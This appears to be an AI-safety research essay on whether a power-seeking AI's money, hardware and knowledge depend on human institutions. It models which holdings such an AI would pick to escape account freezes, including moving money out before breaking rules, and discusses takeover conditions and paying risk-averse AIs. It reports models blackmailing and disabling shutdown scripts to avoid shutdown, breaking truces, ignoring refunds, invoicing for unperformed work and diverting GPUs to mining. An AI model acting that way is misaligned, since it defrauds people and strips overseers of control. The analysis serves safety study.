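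Lee expects that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots would take 10 to 20 years. Cotra thinks in terms of millions of robots and would extrapolate from production growth once a clear trend had begun. The time required depends heavily on how many robots are needed. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled production every year, the total would pass one million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth, assuming none wore out.

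They also disagree about how many people a mostly automated economy would still need. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She asks whether a few thousand might be enough one day, if they wore cameras and earpieces and the AI told them what to do. Lee thinks far more would be needed, because the jobs that robots cannot finish are scattered around the world. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be there to do the rest. Cotra thinks the number matters a great deal for the risk of a takeover, since an AI system could more easily coerce or recruit a few thousand people than a million.

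**Tacit knowledge.** Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on this work by then, because automating it would be profitable. If they haven't, the systems may be able to work it out from textbooks and experiments, doing the job badly at first. Lee is not sure that automating the workers would be profitable, since he suspects that most routine tasks in these factories are already automated.

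Cotra adds that, instead of relying on robots, a system much more intelligent than people might direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological, self-replicating machines. These could do without most of today's industry. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Nobody has much evidence about this route. On robots, Lee's doubts about repair and scale seem well founded, though his estimate of less than 10% within 20 years looks too confident given how much he concedes about software.

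These dependencies support Neyer's warning that a system could destroy the people who keep it running. AI Impacts adds that a system would have to test its ability to make chips and run a grid before it could safely kill everyone, and that people would notice such tests far more easily than deception. A commenter objects that the post lists the system's problems without trying to solve them as the system would, and so misses obvious partial solutions such as stockpiling chips. But a stockpile would only delay the need for new chips, and a system that used the delay to build factories without people's agreement would be doing so in full view.

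### Shut out of clouds and chips

An AI system could lose access to its hardware long before the hardware wears out. A system on rented servers has as little protection as a depositor at a bank. In January 2021 AWS gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before shutting down its hosting over violent posts on the site. A judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the email and other services of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara, which still owned its refinery, went to court in Delhi and got its services back within days.

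Governments can also keep a whole country from buying chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that would tighten these controls. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and would also target Chinese firms that use such chips remotely in other countries' data centres. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify where their chips are. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines.

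None of the three measures is law yet. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for including them in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last they needed to go into the bill, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Commerce Department also issued an interim rule in November without waiting for Congress, according to Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026).

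The rules on servicing matter most for the claim that physical resources keep their value without their suppliers. A Chinese factory would keep any ASML machine it already owns, but ASML would need American permission to service it. Negotiators softened an earlier version that would have banned such servicing outright. A decision made in a third country can thus take away much of a machine's value.

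Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves as possible ways to check where chips are. To use signals, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message is sent, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but not closer.

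The industry's trade association has called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but on 30 November it announced that many of its cloud customers outside the United States would have to install software that can track chips for government audits.

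The checks may be easy to evade. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that a House committee's version allows "periodic" audits as one way to comply, which could give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrive. That version also gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. People already evade existing controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that people are smuggling computers with the company's chips into China.

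Smuggled chips work as well as legal ones, and no one can switch off a chip just by knowing where it is. This gives hardware an advantage over stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze from anywhere. But an excluded AI system would need somewhere to put the chips, and a data centre's demand for electricity is hard to conceal.

### Data centres and power stations at war

Hardware is also vulnerable to people who want to destroy it. In early March 2026, during the war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near one in Bahrain. The Stack, a technology news site, described this as apparently the first physical attack on a data centre belonging to one of the largest cloud companies. Chan reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that water used to put out fires caused more damage. The sites had guards, fences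 and cameras, but these don't protect against drones.

AWS divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another, so that others can take over if one fails. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, all three would fail in the same year only once in a million years. In a war the failures are not independent, because the same enemy can attack every zone. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what the system could withstand. The attacks may have continued after March. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) relays a July claim by Iran's Revolutionary Guards that they had struck the site with cruise missiles.

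AWS said in March that repairs in the Emirates were making progress. Six months later it told customers that it could not restore anything held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates, as Haranas reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Most customers had by then resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Their data survived much better than the machines that held it, but only because AWS had working data centres elsewhere and still honoured their contracts. An AI system that owned a single hidden data centre would have had no other site to move to and no provider with a contract to honour.

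A week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament allowed government bodies to keep data in foreign clouds. Microsoft later reported that one of Russia's first cruise missile strikes had targeted a government data centre.

Ukraine could not move its power stations abroad when Russia began attacking its electricity system on a large scale in October 2022. Between March and May 2024, Russia knocked out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of what Ukraine uses at its winter peak. People endured long power cuts, but the grid as a whole kept working. Repair crews rebuilt substations, sometimes several times, using transformers donated by other countries, and Ukraine imported electricity through a connection to the European grid completed weeks after the invasion. An isolated owner of the same power stations would have lacked most of this help.

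## Which resources a power-seeking AI would choose, and when

Money, hardware and knowledge each kept their value well in some upheavals and poorly in others. An AI system that wanted to build up resources would therefore have to consider how likely different circumstances were and what each resource would be worth in them. A small model shows how it might choose.

### A choice between three holdings

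Suppose a system can put everything it has into money, into computers with their own power supply, or into knowledge such as designs, software and model weights. The scores below are invented and compare what each holding would let the system do, with money in a world of working institutions set to 1.

| Holding | Institutions hold | Exclusion | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
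| Hardware with power | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Knowledge | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Money does best in normal times because it can buy almost anything else. But an excluded system cannot spend it, and it keeps little of its value in a collapse. Hardware does worse under exclusion than in a collapse, because a working state can find the machines and cut off their supplies. Knowledge takes longer to turn into anything useful, but it is hard to take away from a system that has hidden copies.

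If *e* is the chance of exclusion and *c* the chance of collapse, the expected value of a holding is

(1 − e − c) × H + e × X + c × K,

where *H*, *X* and *K* are its scores when institutions hold, under exclusion and in a collapse.

| What the system expects | Money | Hardware | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% exclusion, 5% collapse | **0.85** | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 70% exclusion, no collapse | 0.30 | 0.35 | **0.43** |
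| 70% collapse, no exclusion | 0.34 | **0.42** | 0.36 |

The same system, with the same goals, would hold money in the first case, knowledge in the second and hardware in the third. With these scores, if exclusion is the only risk, money is the best choice until the chance of exclusion reaches about 56%, when knowledge overtakes it. If collapse is the only risk, hardware overtakes money at about 55%.

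That result depends heavily on how useful hardware is in normal times. If hardware scored 0.9 instead of 0.7, perhaps because the system's goals required only computation, it would overtake money at a 29% chance of collapse.

The share of its value that a resource keeps would be a poor guide to the choice on its own. In the model, knowledge keeps 60% of its normal value in a collapse and hardware only 43%, yet hardware scores higher when collapse is likely. Both are worth 0.3 after a collapse, so hardware scores higher only because there is a 30% chance that no collapse comes, in which case it is worth more than knowledge. The scores also depend on how far ahead the system is planning, since unrepaired machines could be very useful for a year and nearly useless after twenty.

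### Warning and conversion

In the model, the first choice is final, but in practice a holder can often convert one resource into another with some loss and delay. Money is usually the easiest to convert, so advance warning helps holders of money the most.

Suppose half of all exclusions come with enough warning for the system to turn its money into knowledge worth 0.4. At a 70% chance of exclusion, holding money is then worth

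0.30 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.44,

which is level with knowledge at 0.43. The chance of exclusion at which the system should give up money rises from 56% to about 71%. If warning always came in time, the system would never do worse by holding money. Better forecasting therefore makes money more attractive, and a system that was good at predicting sanctions might leave its savings in the bank until shortly before they arrived.

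The amount of warning before a resource is cut off varies widely. American businesses got six months to end their ties with the International Criminal Court, Parler had about a day to find a new host, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens within minutes. The time needed to convert one resource into another also varies. A system could copy its weights to another server in hours, but finding a site for a data centre, buying the chips and connecting the power would probably take many months. With a day's notice, a system might be able to save knowledge it already had, but it could not convert a large sum of money into hardware.

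The value of a warning also depends on who else gets it. An excluded holder who hears early can exchange its money at normal prices, because everyone else still wants money. In a banking panic everyone tries to convert at once, so the same deposit buys much less. German shareholders who needed cash in 1922 faced a similar problem.

### When the system's own conduct gets it excluded

People would be most likely to freeze an AI system's accounts because of something it had done, so the chance of exclusion would depend partly on its behavior. The analysis so far has treated that chance as fixed. Suppose instead that it is 10% if the system keeps to the rules and 70% if it breaks them, and that there is no chance of collapse.

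| Holding | Keeps the rules | Breaks the rules | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Hardware | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Knowledge | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

A system that holds money benefits from breaking the rules only if the gain exceeds 0.60, while a system that holds knowledge benefits if the gain exceeds 0.06, so the threat of exclusion is ten times stronger against the system with money. This supports the argument that property gives an AI something to lose, but only for property that other people can make unusable.

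However, the system can turn its money into knowledge before breaking the rules. It then ends up with 0.43 plus whatever it gained, compared with 0.90 for keeping its money and following the rules, so it does better by breaking them if the gain is above 0.47. For gains between 0.47 and 0.60, the threat would no longer stop the system from breaking the rules, but would still give it a reason to move its money beforehand.

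People watching the system could treat a sudden move out of bank deposits as a warning sign. The sign would be ambiguous, because a well-behaved system that feared unfair treatment would do the same.

### Why it would probably hold a mixture

No AI system could keep all its resources in one form for long. Its weights need a computer to run on, the computer needs electricity, and somebody usually has to pay for the electricity. Economists call such resources complements, meaning that each is worth more when its holder also has the others.

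Suppose a system spends a share *h* of its budget on hardware and keeps the rest to pay for power and repairs, and that the amount of computing it gets done is

2 × √(h × (1 − h)).

Output is 1 with an even split, 0.92 when hardware's share is 70%, 0.6 when it is 90%, and 0 when the system spends everything on hardware. The system could make itself noticeably less dependent on its bank by choosing the 70% share, which loses only 8% of its output, and a fairly small chance of exclusion might justify that loss.

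In the earlier model, a system abandons money all at once when the chance of failure passes about 55%. If resources are complements, it would start to diversify at much lower risks and would rarely give up any resource entirely. Someone looking for signs of power-seeking would then need to watch for gradual changes in what a system holds.

### When trying to take over would be rational

Which resources an AI would choose is a separate question from whether it would seek more than people allow. Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets out what would have to be true for an AI to rationally try to take over the world. He says the same conditions apply to smaller steps, such as an AI gathering resources or copying itself to outside computers.

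A power-seeking AI needs to be able to make plans, follow them through and consider taking over as one of its options. It also has to care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. In Carlsmith's example, an AI has a coding task due in ten minutes. Extra computing power might help, but the AI may not have time to hack into any. It would have even less use for a power station, and the risk of a currency reform next year would not matter to it. Many of the tasks that companies want AI to do are short, so the choice between money and hardware matters mainly for systems given longer jobs, such as running a company for five years.

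The remaining condition is that the system has more incentive to try to gain power than to take its best harmless option. Carlsmith compares these options much as he does for the employee who could steal from her company, and institutions can restrain a system for the same reasons they restrain her.

When resources depend on institutions, seizing power can also be worth less than it seems. Carlsmith imagines someone who would like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but could only take it by destroying it with nuclear weapons, leaving a wasteland to rule. Similarly, a takeover that brought down banks, power companies and chip factories would leave an AI with less of value, at least until it could run an economy without people.

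An AI that could easily take over in many ways could choose one that preserved the economy. Dependence on institutions therefore restrains an AI most when takeover is possible but would be difficult or very damaging.

A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expects a misaligned AI's values to overlap so little with people's that its best harmless option would be worth close to zero to it. The commenter also does not expect people to commit successfully to sharing resources with it. Without such a commitment the objection seems right, because a system that can't own anything loses nothing when people freeze its accounts, so the natural response is to give it some resources.

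### Paying AIs that dislike risk

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AI systems so that each extra unit of money or computing power matters less to them than the last, and then paying them to cooperate. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The hope is that even if its other goals turned out to be bad, it would prefer a safe wage to a risky rebellion.

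Without risk aversion the wage would be absurd. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe. If twice the resources are worth twice as much to it, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. The proposal recommends aiming for something closer to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. This score can never exceed 1, and it reaches 0.98 at about $394, so everything else in the universe adds only 0.02.

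If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will actually pay it *x* dollars, it cooperates when

0.51 × u(x) > 0.50.

The smallest payment that works is about $394. An AI that discounts the future at 10% a year would accept this as a wage of roughly ten cents a day. An AI with risk aversion 10,000 times weaker would accept $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for very capable labour.

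The AI's trust that it will be paid matters much more than the amount. If the AI thought the chance of payment was only 49%, no sum would be enough, because even infinite wealth would score only 0.49. The proposal suggests building trust through a long record of payments, a charitable trust with a legal duty to AIs, or property rights. It also notes that AIs might doubt promises of payment in the distant future, because society may have changed radically by then. Delaying payment by five years raises the amount needed only from $394 to $633 if the AI's trust stays the same, but an AI that expected an upheaval would trust the promise less. The scheme would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain its rebellion would succeed, because it could not be more confident of being paid than of winning.

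Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. An extremely cautious AI would be unlikely to attempt world domination, but it would reliably commit small thefts that were almost certain to succeed. For example, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than earn $394 with a 51% chance of getting paid.

Risk aversion would also change which resources an AI preferred to hold. Suppose it values each score in the first model by its square root, a simple form of risk aversion, and faces only the risk of exclusion. It would then give up money at a 27% chance of exclusion instead of 56%, switching first to hardware and then, above about 41%, to knowledge. *Risk-Averse AIs* predicts that such systems would avoid risky investments and therefore stay fairly poor. But a bank deposit is a risky investment for a system that people could shut out at any time. Making AIs cautious without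 making their accounts secure might push them towards the resources that are hardest to freeze, which would also make threats to freeze their assets less effective. The proposed wages are small enough to limit this danger, since $394 is far too little to build a data centre.

### What an AI agent can hold in 2026

AI systems generally cannot legally own anything at present, and some American states have made this explicit. Under a 2022 Idaho statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states with bills since 2022 that would deny AI systems personhood, declare them not conscious or do something similar. Four bills have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports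 that Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved another by 94 votes to 2, and criticises such laws for settling the question permanently while the science is still uncertain.

Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, is considering a move in the other direction. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed "artificial intelligence company" in which an AI agent would run daily affairs under state supervision. At the agent's direction, the company could own and sell property, take on obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its single member would be a person or a corporation. The state official who would run the scheme wrote the plan with the head of a company that is building it.

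The proposal has met resistance. In October, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reports that the plan was still only a proposal in mid-November. That month, Hoel and Aguirre argued in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that granting AI legal personhood would be unjustified and disastrous, even in the limited form that corporations have.

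Companies of this sort could make exclusion harder. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca, who points out that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split one business into many with very little capital each. Zucca's concern is who pays when they cause harm. Splitting would also protect savings, since a system that spread its money evenly over a hundred companies would lose only 1% if a bank froze one of them. Zucca also notes that many such entities would run on the same model. If banks could identify the model, they could shut out all hundred companies at once.

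For now, agents use accounts and contracts that belong to someone else. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a café in Stockholm run by an agent named Mona. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, signed the lease and then gave Mona a budget and control of the business. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes another experiment, in which an agent got a checking account with $250 in it and a virtual Visa card with $100. Both agents could spend money they did not own. The account holder can exclude an agent in this position by changing the password, without needing a court or a sanctions list. An agent that understood this might rate its chance of exclusion far above 10%, although holding a cryptocurrency key directly would make it less dependent on the account holder.

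### How agents have handled money

The best-known test with a real business began in 2025, when Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). The shopkeeper, which staff called Claudius, lost money. Anthropic recalled in December that employees had talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and that it had once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. By then the shop was in its second phase, with stronger models and better tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that it had become profitable but still struggled with legal difficulties and manipulative customers.

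*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) has a model run a simulated vending machine, partly to measure how well models can acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require. Every model tested had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it forgot its orders or misread a delivery schedule.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which each model starts with $500 and runs the machine for a simulated year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of about $15,500, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times the best model's average.

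Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in several Claude models, and describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards that behaviour after the previous model had improved. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* covers a version in which several agents compete at the same location. Across all its runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for a GPT model. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices might break American competition law, but later moved towards a similar arrangement. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty.

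That reasoning bears on whether AIs would respect institutions. Opus 5 knew the rule but appears to have given it little weight when it saw no enforcement. The commenter who answered Barnett expected a self-interested property owner to behave the same way. It also wasn't a good strategy. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

Real markets have been much harder. In Andon Labs' newest test, models invent and run their own businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, along with bank accounts, debit cards and payment services. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show a loss for all fifteen:

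| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first largely by spending very little. Three days is a short time to build a business, and all five of its businesses might have looked worse than the others after a month without customers.

The test also shows how institutions built for people can obstruct agents. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Some sign-up forms required a date of birth. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to make one up, while Gemini 4 Neon made one up twice. Such requirements can shut an honest agent out of an ordinary service even if nobody decided to exclude it.

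Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a cruder experiment, in which seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. One of them, Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. The experimenters voided the invoices, and none of the seven models earned anything in 72 hours.

Their running costs may be more informative than their conduct. The seven agents used about $2,800 of computing in those three days, or roughly $133 a day each. If they had paid for it themselves, each would have spent its $300 in a little over two days. An agent in that position needs income before it has to choose where to store wealth.

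### What models have sought without instructions

In all these business tests, people told the agents to make money. The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 state that the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". The results therefore don't show whether a model with some other goal would seek money as a means to it.

Other tests come closer, such as the 2025 scenarios in which some models tried blackmail to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds cases of models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. In a test by Palisade Research, some OpenAI models disabled a shutdown script and kept solving maths problems. This is evidence for self-preservation, another of the means on Bostrom's list, but it doesn't show what the models would have chosen to own.

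There are also reports of models acquiring resources without being asked to. For example, researchers at Alibaba reported that an agent in training had diverted some of its GPUs to mining cryptocurrency. If this was an attempt to gain resources, the agent was turning computing power into money, the opposite of what we would expect on the physical view. But an agent that tries many commands during training may stumble on mining without any plan for the proceeds, so this is weak evidence that it preferred money to computing power.

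The clearest case of a model spending money on itself comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which describes an experiment where Claude agents traded goods on behalf of the company's staff. One employee let her agent buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls.

### An experiment with failing institutions

None of these tests shows how a model's preferences change when it expects a bank to fail or an account to close. Vending-Bench 2 comes closest, because trusted suppliers can go out of business and agents do better if they have alternatives. A small change to such a simulation could make the bank unreliable too.

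The agents would need a goal unrelated to wealth, such as translating as many old manuscripts as possible in a simulated year. They could leave their earnings in the bank, pay for computing in advance, buy their own servers or spend time building better translation tools. The experimenters would randomly assign each agent a 10% or 70% chance that the bank would close its account, or a 70% chance that the whole banking system would fail. Some agents would get a week's warning and others none. The experimenters would look at what the agents held before anything went wrong, since afterwards those with frozen accounts would have no choice.

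If agents choose roughly as the model suggests, those at high risk of exclusion should hold less money and more tools, and those promised a warning should keep their money longer. Repeating the test with agents that have very different goals would show whether resources have any general ranking. If agents built to translate, find prime numbers and raise money for charity all changed their holdings in the same way, the sceptics' doubts about prediction would look weaker. In another version, agents could do better by cheating, but cheating would raise their chance of exclusion. The experimenters could then see whether the agents that cheated had moved their money first.

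Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because models often recognise tests and may not treat a simulated bankruptcy as they would a real one. Their training data also includes a great deal of human advice about spreading risk, so an agent told that its bank has a 70% chance of failing might diversify just because that is the standard advice. Experimenters would learn more by leaving out the odds and letting the agents find scattered signs of trouble, such as a late transfer or a news story about the bank's losses. An agent that noticed these signs and moved its money without a prompt would be taking the bank's possible failure into account in its plans. The experimenters could then check whether it also moved its money when it was about to break the rules itself.
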